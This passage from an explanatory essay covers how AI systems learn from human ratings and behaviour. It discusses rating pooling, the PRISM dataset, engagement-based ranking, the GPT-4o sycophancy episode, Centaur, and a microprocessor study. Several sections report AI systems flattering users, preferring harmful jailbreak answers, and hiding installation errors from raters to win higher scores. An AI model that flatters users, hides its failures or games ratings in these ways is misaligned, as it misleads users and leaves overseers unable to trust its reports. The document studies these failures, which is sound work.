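Quiet now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about music versus quiet and nobody's favourite is an open window. Quiet gains because everyone prefers it to the traffic noise from an open window, just as answer B gained from its easy win over C in Xing's example.

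The music lovers can get their way by lying. If they all claim to prefer traffic noise to quiet, quiet's average falls to 40%, open windows rise to 50%, and music wins with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers can have the same incentive to misreport their preferences. A company that collected more ratings from people with this incentive would get more of the same false reports.

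Pooling is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people's disagreements vary independently and in the same way for every option, then, under mild further conditions, the reward model ranks the options by their true averages. This might be roughly true of people's tastes in the wording of a recipe. It is much less likely when a choice matters a lot to a few people and little to most.

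For example, they imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families pay for college. Their ratings teach the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a few seconds of reading, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

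### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in a real dataset. Half of its ratings came from people asked to pick the more helpful of two answers, and half from people asked to pick the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each half and on both together. They gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They also measured how often each model matched people's choice of the more helpful of two harmless answers.

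| Training data and method | How often the model preferred the harmful answer | How often it agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, standard method | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness ratings, standard method | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, standard method | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, cautious method | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness ratings rarely preferred a harmful answer, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. A model trained on both sets of ratings judged helpfulness fairly well but still preferred the harmful answer for a quarter of the prompts.

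The cautious method in the last row estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of just one. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or used different standards, even if nobody recorded who they were or what they were asked to do. The method scores each answer near the bottom of its range, so an answer that looks excellent by one standard and terrible by another does badly.

Most of the improvement came from that last step, judging answers by their lowest plausible scores. When the researchers estimated the ranges but judged answers by their average scores, the model preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of the prompts, which was worse than the standard method. Using the lowest plausible scores is another pooling rule that the researchers had to choose. It suits a chatbot that might give dangerous instructions. In the office it would favour quiet, but it could also let one colleague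 who hated every sound stop the other 99 from talking. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Recording who said what

Much of this hidden context would be visible if datasets recorded who made each judgement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) attempts this. 1,500 English-speaking participants from 75 countries rated language models' answers, and a pseudonymous identifier links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The researchers encouraged conversations about values and controversial subjects, where they expected people to disagree.

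Participants first described their values, their background and how they used language models. They also wrote a "constitution" of two to five sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. Then they asked a question of their own and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest and rated two new answers at each turn. The software recorded each rating as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the numbers so they wouldn't influence participants.

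These ratings contain more information than choices between two answers. If Ana gives two answers 90 and 30 while Ben gives them 55 and 60, Ana's ratings differ by 12 times as much as Ben's, but we can't tell whether she cares 12 times as much or just likes to use the whole slider. The dataset includes samples matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity, but it has an average of only 20 people per country, all of whom speak English.

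*PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to study personalised fine-tuning, which means further training a language model to suit a particular person. This avoids pooling, so Ana can get detailed answers and Ben short ones without anyone deciding whose taste matters more. But it requires learning about each person separately. An average conversation in PRISM has 3.4 turns and yields at most about nine ratings, which isn't much evidence of what someone wants. A model can fill the gaps with ratings from similar people, but then its designers have to decide what makes two people similar.

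Personalisation also can't settle choices that affect several people at once. The colleagues who like music can wear headphones, but a self-driving car can't follow both its passenger's wishes and those of the pedestrian in front of it if they conflict. If its designers knew who wanted what, they could work out which choice would follow from majority rule, from averaging and from protecting the worst-off person. In the office, if the 40 colleagues who prefer quiet cared only slightly, majority rule and averaging would both lead to music. Protecting the worst-off might still lead to quiet, and the colleagues would have to decide how much that mattered.

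## What clicks, ratings and thumbs-up record

Apps like Facebook, YouTube and ChatGPT log what people watch, skip, like and rate, on the scale of a billion people. No survey has asked that many people about their values. The companies that run these apps already use the logs to try to work out what people want, and then to decide what to show them next.

### From a click to a training signal

Suppose Jonas opens a video app to find out how to bleed a radiator. The app uses records of what he and other people have done to predict how he will react to each video. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows him the videos with the highest totals. Suppose a like counts 1 and each minute of viewing counts 0.1. If the app predicts that he will watch all of a two-minute video and has a 30% chance of liking it, that video scores 0.5. If it predicts that he will watch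 a rambling video for nine minutes and has a 10% chance of liking it, that video scores 1 and ranks higher. What he does next becomes training data for later predictions.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company has to choose how much weight to give each prediction. An A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different groups of users, can show which weights keep people coming back, but not whether that is the right goal.

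Companies train chatbots in a similar way. The model writes answers to a prompt, and the company scores each answer with one or more reward signals, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. One of these signals can come from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer.

Jonas's behaviour can be misleading evidence of what he values. He may keep watching on impulse, much as Nadia did with her phone. He may give a video a thumbs-up because the presenter sounds confident, before he has found out whether the repair works. The log records a click on the best of ten bad videos the same way as a click on the best of ten good ones.

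The app also influences the behaviour it learns from. People follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so after a while even a feed of accounts they chose reflects earlier rankings. People who post learn what gets attention and make more of it. *Ranking for Engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this feedback loop to study its effects on misinformation and polarisation. The evidence that ranking changes people's attitudes is mixed. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political polarisation within three months, although it couldn't detect effects from changes in what everybody posts.

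### When longer sessions leave people worse off

Even a company that only wanted to make its users happy could harm them by judging their happiness from their engagement. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

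Their model divides a user into an impulsive part and a forward-looking part, and treats the second part's preferences as the user's real ones. After each video there is a probability p that the impulsive part makes the user watch another without thinking. Otherwise the forward-looking part decides. It gets an average value v from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each video also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Then, if the user opens the app at all:

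expected number of videos = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the user wants, and the second covers the extra ones the user watches on impulse. The user opens the app only if the expected benefit isn't negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so Jonas wants to watch five videos on average. The company makes its videos more and more moreish, which raises p:

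| Probability of watching another on impulse (p) | Average videos watched | Net benefit to Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The company can see only how many videos Jonas watches. That number rises until he suddenly stops using the app. It peaks at 15 videos, where the benefit to him has fallen to zero.

If the company raised q instead of p, by making videos that Jonas wanted to watch more of, he would watch more and also benefit more. The company can't tell the two cases apart from session lengths alone, because swapping p and q doesn't change how often sessions of each length occur. Jonas watches 6.5 videos on average whether q is 0.8 and p is 0.6 or the values are swapped, but he gains 8.5 on average in the first case and only 1 in the second.

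Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they wanted to spend. Jonas wanted to watch five videos in the first case and only 2.5 in the second. A few hundred honest answers from people like him could therefore separate cases that the session logs can't. They don't recommend simply minimising unwanted viewing, because people who never open the app have no unwanted viewing.

Impulsive viewing isn't always bad in the model, because moreish videos may also be more enjoyable. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, Jonas benefits most when he watches about 6.2 videos. Engagement is greatest at about 19.7 videos, where his benefit is back to zero. A company that increased engagement would help him at first and then harm him, and it couldn't tell from session lengths when to stop.

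Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging selection of videos isn't the best one for users, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with less valuable videos. For example, Jonas might sit through a series of radiator videos when one short video would have been enough. If no video is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, maximising engagement is nearly best for users. The model doesn't show which case applies to real apps. It also makes the normative assumption that what is best for users is what their forward-looking side wants.

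### What Twitter's ranking showed people

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and covered the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

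The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness after reading | +0.12 |
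| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The differences in what people wanted were small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average ranked tweet would be rated higher than about 52% of the recent ones, and the average ranked political tweet would be rated lower than about 57% of them. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed.

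The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences by picking the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see from the roughly 20 collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But nearly all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as in Twitter's feed. Anyone who wanted people to hear from their opponents would have reason to dislike this feed too.

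The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users, and the study covered only one point in time. Having only 20 tweets to choose from may also have affected the simulated feed. Someone who would have welcomed a polite post from the other side may not have found one, especially since Twitter had picked about half of the tweets for engagement.

### Flattery that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). More worryingly, the model also validated users' doubts,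 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the model's memory and attempts to use more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

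Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives a candid answer 10 points and a flattering one 8. Adding thumbs data gives the flattering answer 1.5 more points, and another change gives it 1 more. The candid answer stays ahead with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores higher, 10.5 to 10.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the update for several reasons. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, write that these users were also more likely to come back daily. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and launched it. Afterwards, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let concerns about a model's behaviour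 block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and try some updates on volunteers first.

How much the thumbs data was to blame is still unclear. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as giving too much weight to conversations users had liked. They also report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, so the signal added in April can't be the whole explanation.

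OpenAI could investigate by retraining the model without each change in turn and measuring how much each version flattered people. It reports no such comparison in either of its accounts. Even that comparison might not establish how much of the blame belongs to the thumbs data. In the invented example, removing either change would restore the candid answer, so one could hold each fully responsible.

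People's attachment to a product is hard to interpret. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, some users felt they had lost a friend. Users protested again when OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, although only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. The protesters may have valued something that OpenAI had overlooked, or GPT-4o may itself have created the attachment.

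### Raters who see only part of what happened

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job can rate the advice before they know how it turned out. They also may not see the web pages the chatbot read. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what an AI system learns from raters who see only part of what it did.

In their main example, a system has to install a driver for a graphics card and then CUDA, software for running programs on the card. The driver installs correctly but CUDA fails. The rater sees only a log of the results, and gives 1 point for the driver and takes off 5 for a visible error. In the first attempt, the log includes the error message. In the second, the system adds a command that hides error messages. Neither attempt leaves the user with a working copy of CUDA, but the first scores −4 and the second scores 1, so a system trained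 on these ratings learns to hide its errors.

Raters could become suspicious of logs that don't mention CUDA, but the system may not have tried to install it. If a rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the log hides a failure, the log is worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to her, which is much better than −4. In the simulations, training favoured honest logs only when raters were suspicious enough and objected strongly enough to the hiding itself.

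Suspicious raters can also cause problems. In another of the paper's examples, NumPy prints nothing when it installs successfully. If raters assume that silence means the system didn't try, the system learns to print a long log that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole meeting proving how much she did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They call hiding errors deceptive inflation, because it improves the system's ratings by making raters overestimate its work.

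"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if ratings favour a suboptimal behaviour over the best one, the suboptimal behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The result holds even with unlimited ratings, but it assumes that a given course of events always looks the same to the rater and that raters follow the softmax rule given what they believe.

Training can do better if it accounts for what raters believe when they see a log. In four simulated tests, standard training never found the best behaviour. A method given the raters' beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the system still hid its errors. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the system was hiding errors, so the ratings don't show how much users object to the hiding. Raters would need to see the commands as well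 as the log.

### What improves the signal

Clicks and ratings can still help companies give people what they want. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall. Some of the best evidence for combining engagement data with direct questions to users comes from Meta.

Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that when Meta's earlier rules identified a video as a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. Meta then calibrated its engagement data against the survey answers by training a small model to predict those answers from its existing predictions of people's engagement. This raised the figure to 63.2%.

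Meta then added the new model's scores to its ranking and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and engagement rose by 5.2%. These are Meta's own figures, and it judged the ranking partly by the same kind of survey it had used to train the model. Still, the results show that engagement and reported satisfaction can improve together, which is possible in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

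The choice of question matters too. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey that asked people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. Predictions of who would return the next day were 78% accurate without the answers and 83% accurate with them. Asking whether a video was worth people's time, or matched their interests, brought no significant improvement. Those questions may still be better measures of satisfaction, because people can return to an app they don't think is worth their time.

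In a 14-day trial, using the predicted answers in the ranking increased sessions per user by 0.03% and reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues, who work at Meta, accept that this doesn't establish a longer-term benefit. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, returning to an app is better evidence that it is good for the user than staying on it, because the forward-looking part of the user decides whether to open the app. But users also returned more often to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so returning doesn't prove that an app is good for them.

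There is less evidence for delayed ratings. Jonas could give a more informed rating a week after bleeding his radiator than at the end of the video. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it reported no results when it announced the change.

User controls let people correct a system directly. Facebook has a "Not Interested" button for its short videos, which Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) describes as a way for the algorithm to learn from its mistakes. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive such explicit signals, so most of the data still come from engagement. Controls also can't protect people from their own short-term wants, since someone who likes flattery can ask a chatbot for more of it.

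A company can also change the goal of its ranking. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and one that gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Over two months, the researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week. The redesigned feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. The researchers had decided beforehand that less toxicity and more constructive conversation would be an improvement, which they could not have learned from clicks alone.

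## From predicting behaviour to finding the mechanism behind it

A company that ranks videos only needs to predict what Jonas will do next, but building a machine that wants things the way people do also requires understanding the cognitive mechanism behind his behaviour. Psychologists try to infer such mechanisms from what people do, and they now have records of millions of choices. Two older results, one about machines and one about minds, show what we cannot determine from such records alone.

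### A box with two buttons

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and watching its outputs. He proved that for some machines, any given pair of internal states can be told apart by an experiment, but no single experiment can always establish which state the machine started in. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to quantum physics, where one can't measure a particle's position and speed at once.

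A box with two buttons and a light is enough to show the problem:

| State | Light | Left button leads to | Right button leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | State 4 | State 3 |
| 2 | Off | State 1 | State 3 |
| 3 | Off | State 4 | State 4 |
| 4 | On | State 2 | State 2 |

Suppose the light is off and the box is in state 1, but we don't know the state. If we press the left button, the light comes on, so the box must have started in state 1 or state 3. Either way, it is now in state 4, so its later behaviour can't show which. If we press the right button instead, the light stays off, so the box must have started in state 1 or state 2. Either way, it is now in state 3. Even though we know exactly how the box works, we can't determine that it started in state 1, whichever button we press first.

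Asking people about a choice can change how they make it. If a researcher asks a woman whether she would report a colleague for stealing, she may think about it for the first time, and nobody can then find out what she would have done if she hadn't been asked.

With many boxes, we can estimate how common each starting state is. Suppose we have a million boxes with their lights off, and we press the left button on a random half and the right button on the others. If the light comes on in 70% of the first half and 30% of the second, then about 30% of all the boxes started in state 3, 40% in state 1 and 30% in state 2. We still can't tell which state a particular box started in. Similarly, a large experiment can show how common a state of mind is without showing who is in it.

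Here we knew the design of the box. If we don't, its behaviour may not reveal the design, because different designs can behave identically. One box might switch its light on and off with alternate presses. Another might count presses from one to four, start again, and light up on odd numbers. We couldn't tell these two apart with any sequence of presses. A third box might behave like the first for a thousand presses and then stick, so a record of those presses wouldn't rule it out.

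### Two ways to turn a letter

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about whether the mind stores an abstract description or something like a picture when someone imagines an object. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour alone could not settle the question.

One of his examples was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, who showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of filled and empty squares, turns it a few degrees at a time until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored letter. On the description theory, the mind holds a list of facts about the letter's lines and angles, including its tilt, say 120 degrees. It lowers this number to 110, then 100, and so on to zero, then compares the list with a stored one. If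 each step covers 10 degrees and takes 0.02 seconds, both theories predict the same answer after 0.24 seconds.

Anderson generalised this. Let T be a mental step that changes one picture into another, and let f translate each picture into a description without losing any distinctions. Then there is a matching step for descriptions:

T* = f · T · f⁻¹

Read from right to left, this translates the description back into a picture, changes the picture, and translates the result into a new description. A mind that worked this way would go through the same sequence of steps as one that used pictures, and would take the same time if it could do the extra translation fast enough. Often there is a simpler way to do the matching step. For tilted letters, one only has to change the angle.

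A theory of the mind therefore needs to specify both what the mind stores and how it uses what it stores, and we can compensate for a change in one by changing the other. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about planners and reward functions has the same structure.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusion. One fallacy he listed was the assumption that the states of one theory can be translated into those of a competing theory and back without loss. This assumption would fail if the description recorded only that a letter leaned to the left, because no process could then recover the exact angle. A theory with such descriptions would predict different behaviour from the picture theory, and an experiment could reject it.

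Anderson allowed for much of this. He pointed out that most models make different predictions, and that disproving one also disproves every model that makes the same predictions. He also thought that simplicity and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one format or several, though not what the formats are. Evidence from the brain could in principle settle the matter, but he thought this unlikely. In his view, psychologists should aim for a model that predicts intelligent behaviour in a wide range of situations and not worry that other models might do so equally well.

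An engineer might also be satisfied with that. But two models that agree on every situation in the record may disagree on one outside it, as they did about Marta and the injured cyclist.

### What ten thousand gambles can show

Suppose Sofia chooses a certain €10 over a 50% chance of €25. Perhaps each extra euro matters less to her than the last, and she values money by its square root. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × √25 = 2.5 to her, and the certain €10 is worth √10, or about 3.2. Or perhaps she values every euro equally but is pessimistic and treats a 50% chance as 35%, so the gamble is worth only €8.75 to her.

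Raising the prize to €36 would show which theory is right, even though a million people turning down the original gamble would not. If Sofia values money by its square root, the new gamble is worth 3 and she should still refuse. If she is pessimistic, it is worth €12.60 and she should accept. As with the toll on Marta's fast road, changing the choice helps more than collecting more data on the same one.

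In 2021, Joshua Peterson and colleagues applied this idea on a large scale. They collected people's choices on more than ten thousand gambling problems and used machine learning to search for theories of risky choice, considering only those that psychologists could interpret. They found one that predicted choices more accurately than the classic theories.

Noisy choices make it hard to tell whether a theory has failed. If a theory gives Sofia a 70% chance of refusing a gamble and she accepts, it may have missed something about her, or she may just have felt lucky. In 2020, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths proposed a way round this called scientific regret minimisation, and applied it to the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. They train a flexible model, such as a neural network, to predict as many choices as it can, then look for choices that it predicts well and the simple theory predicts badly.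 Since those choices were predictable, the theory must be missing something.

The flexible model doesn't have to be understandable, because researchers use it to find the cases worth studying. But it usually needs a large dataset from the same experiment, which most psychologists don't have.

### Ten million choices in one model

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model that researchers can use for many experiments without collecting a new dataset each time. Centaur is a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments.

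The researchers wrote out each person's whole session as text, including the instructions, each choice and its outcome. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded people's responses. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a set of new ones, equal to 0.15% of the originals. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that weren't in Psych-101. One took a game about spaceships from the training data and made it about magic carpets, with the same rules. Another offered three options where a similar game in the training data had offered two. A third tested logical reasoning, a subject the team had deliberately left out of the training data.

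The study reports the average log-likelihood of people's responses. Converted to probabilities (more precisely, geometric means), the results show how likely each model typically thought the response that a person actually gave:

| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar game, new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
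| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. Its largest advantage was in the game with three options, partly because the researchers had fitted the specialised model to the game with two options. That model did little better than guessing in the three-option game, and one designed for three options might have done much better.

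In these tests, Centaur's input includes the person's earlier choices, which helps a lot because someone who has chosen the left-hand slot machine nine times in a row will probably choose it again. Binz and colleagues therefore had Centaur play some of the games from start to finish, with its own earlier choices in place of a person's. In a game where players choose repeatedly between two slot machines, it scored 54.1 on average and people scored 52.8. In the spaceship game, some people work out where each choice leads, some repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and others do a mixture of both. Centaur's simulated players varied in the same way.

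The team also tested whether Centaur predicts human behaviour better than artificial behaviour. In a study where people guessed how other players would behave in economic games, it predicted human players correctly 64% of the time and artificial players 35% of the time. The people in the original study also found the artificial players harder to predict.

These results are impressive for a single model, but they don't establish how much Centaur relies on the instructions. A direct test would be to change the instructions so that a person would respond differently, for example by asking for the lowest score instead of the highest, while leaving the rest of the text unchanged. If Centaur still predicted the old responses, it would be relying on patterns in the record rather than understanding the task. The magic-carpet test can't show this, because people should play that game the same way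 as the spaceship game.

### Comparing the model with the brain

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur's internal activity with people's brain activity. They used scans of 94 people who had each made 300 choices in the magic-carpet game or an abstract version of it. For each person and brain region, they fitted a linear formula that predicted brain activity from the numbers inside Centaur, then tested it on scans they had not used for fitting. Centaur's numbers predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's, although nobody had trained Centaur on brain data.

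A second comparison used scans of five people reading 1,000 short sentences. Centaur again did better than Llama, but its correlation was only 0.007 higher, with a confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013. The difference was not statistically significant at any single layer of the model.

The first comparison is better evidence that Centaur tracks some of the same things as the brain than that it processes them in the same way. Any system that predicts people's choices well probably has to track what they have just won and what they expect next, and the brain also responds to both. But two systems can process the same information differently. If a brain used pictures and a model used descriptions, we could still predict one from the other if the translation between them was simple enough. A traditional psychological model did much worse in the same analysis, but it also has far fewer internal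 numbers for the formula to work with.

### From a prediction to a rule

Binz and colleagues make a stronger case for Centaur as a tool for finding theories. They used it for scientific regret minimisation on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, far too few to train a flexible model from scratch. Participants chose between two products, each rated positively or negatively by four experts who varied in reliability.

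The original study had considered whether people count the positive ratings, weight them by each expert's reliability, or follow the best expert who preferred one of the products. Binz and colleagues gave the record to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason step by step, and asked it to explain what participants were doing. One of its explanations was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert only to break ties. This strategy fitted the choices better than any of the original three.

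It still fitted much worse than Centaur, so the researchers looked at the ten choices where the gap was largest. In all ten, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average:

score = σ × (score from following the best experts) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

In the part that follows the best experts, a positive rating from the best one counts as 1, and ratings from the others count as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If σ is 0.7, a kettle that only the best expert likes scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. A rival that only the two least reliable experts like scores 0.7 × 0.375 + 0.3 × 2 ≈ 0.86 and loses. If all three of the other experts like the rival, it scores about 1.51 and wins. The tie-breaking rule would choose the rival in both cases.

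The researchers compared the rules using the Akaike information criterion, which measures fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better). The tie-breaking rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the weighted average 71.7. The team had turned the predictions of Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter model, into a one-line formula with no loss of accuracy on this task.

Adding the new rule also changed the experiment's conclusion. The evidence had favoured the theory that people weight each expert by reliability, but it now favoured a combination of two simpler strategies. A theory that wins such a comparison may only be the best of those that researchers thought to include.

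The new rule needs a further test, because the researchers designed it after looking at choices from the same experiment they used to score it. Even if it passes, it may not describe how people decide, because someone who blends both strategies in every choice could look much like someone who switches between them from one choice to the next. Experiments could try to tell the two apart, perhaps by interrupting people or timing their responses.

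### Whether Centaur explains anything

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur offers no cognitive mechanism, so its accuracy cannot confirm any claim about the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also denies that matching people's behaviour shows that a model works as people do. Binz and colleagues partly accept this. They describe Centaur as a computational model and say the next step is to translate it into a unified theory of human cognition. They and their critics disagree mostly about how much work remains.

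Another objection in *Not Even Wrong* is that Centaur and the participants didn't do the same task. Psych-101 includes 463 people's responses in the Go/No-Go task, where people typically have to respond quickly to one signal and hold back when they see another. This is hard because they have to stop a finger that has already started to move. Centaur receives a written account of the signals and responses, and people reading the same text would have no movement to stop. Centaur may still predict how often people respond when they should hold back, but it can't do so through the same difficulty in stopping a movement.

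Values are an even harder target. The experiments in Psych-101 are mainly about learning and decision-making, often for points in artificial games. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that the data come disproportionately from Western, educated and relatively rich people, and omit participant details such as age and personality. They report that Centaur also predicted people's behaviour in a moral decision-making test based on the Moral Machine, but predicting which characters people will save doesn't explain why they care about those characters.

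### A chip with nothing hidden

Recording what happens inside the brain as well as what people do might get us further. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested this idea on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This processor from early home computers is almost identical to the one in the Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped all its connections and built a simulation accurate enough to run the original games.

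The simulation let Jonas and Kording record the state of all 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches, and remove any one of them without disturbing the rest. No neuroscientist has that kind of access to a brain. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours. They then applied standard neuroscience methods to see whether these would lead to the explanation of the chip found in engineering textbooks.

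A processor reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers. A decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals, which switch on the part of the chip that does arithmetic. The chip stores the result and reads the next instruction. The adding circuit is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording similarly removed a chip's transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. These 385 transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding, that a particular game happens to need when it starts, so it would be wrong to conclude that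 the chip has transistors specifically for *Donkey Kong*.

Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond to particular things. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity varied strongly with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. They knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors they show directly helped set the brightness. Researchers studying values could easily mistake this kind of correlation for a mechanism. A brain cell that became active whenever Anna passed someone begging might be part of her concern for him, or it might respond to the noise of the station entrance.

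Other methods were partly successful. A statistical test of which parts of the chip influence which others correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers the chip is working on, affect the accumulator, which holds results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the opposite direction, and in *Donkey Kong* it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both are real features of the chip, but they don't explain how it runs a program.

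Longer recordings of the same games would not have fixed this. Jonas and Kording recorded only the games starting up, so much of what the chip can do never appeared in the data. Their method for finding patterns assumed that signals add together, which isn't how transistors work. Most importantly, the explanation has several levels, and none of the methods grouped transistors into gates, gates into an adder, and the adder into a machine that follows instructions.

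The complete wiring diagram made it possible to build a simulation that predicts everything the chip will do. But the simulation is a copy of the chip, so someone who had only the simulation would still have to work out how it runs *Donkey Kong*.

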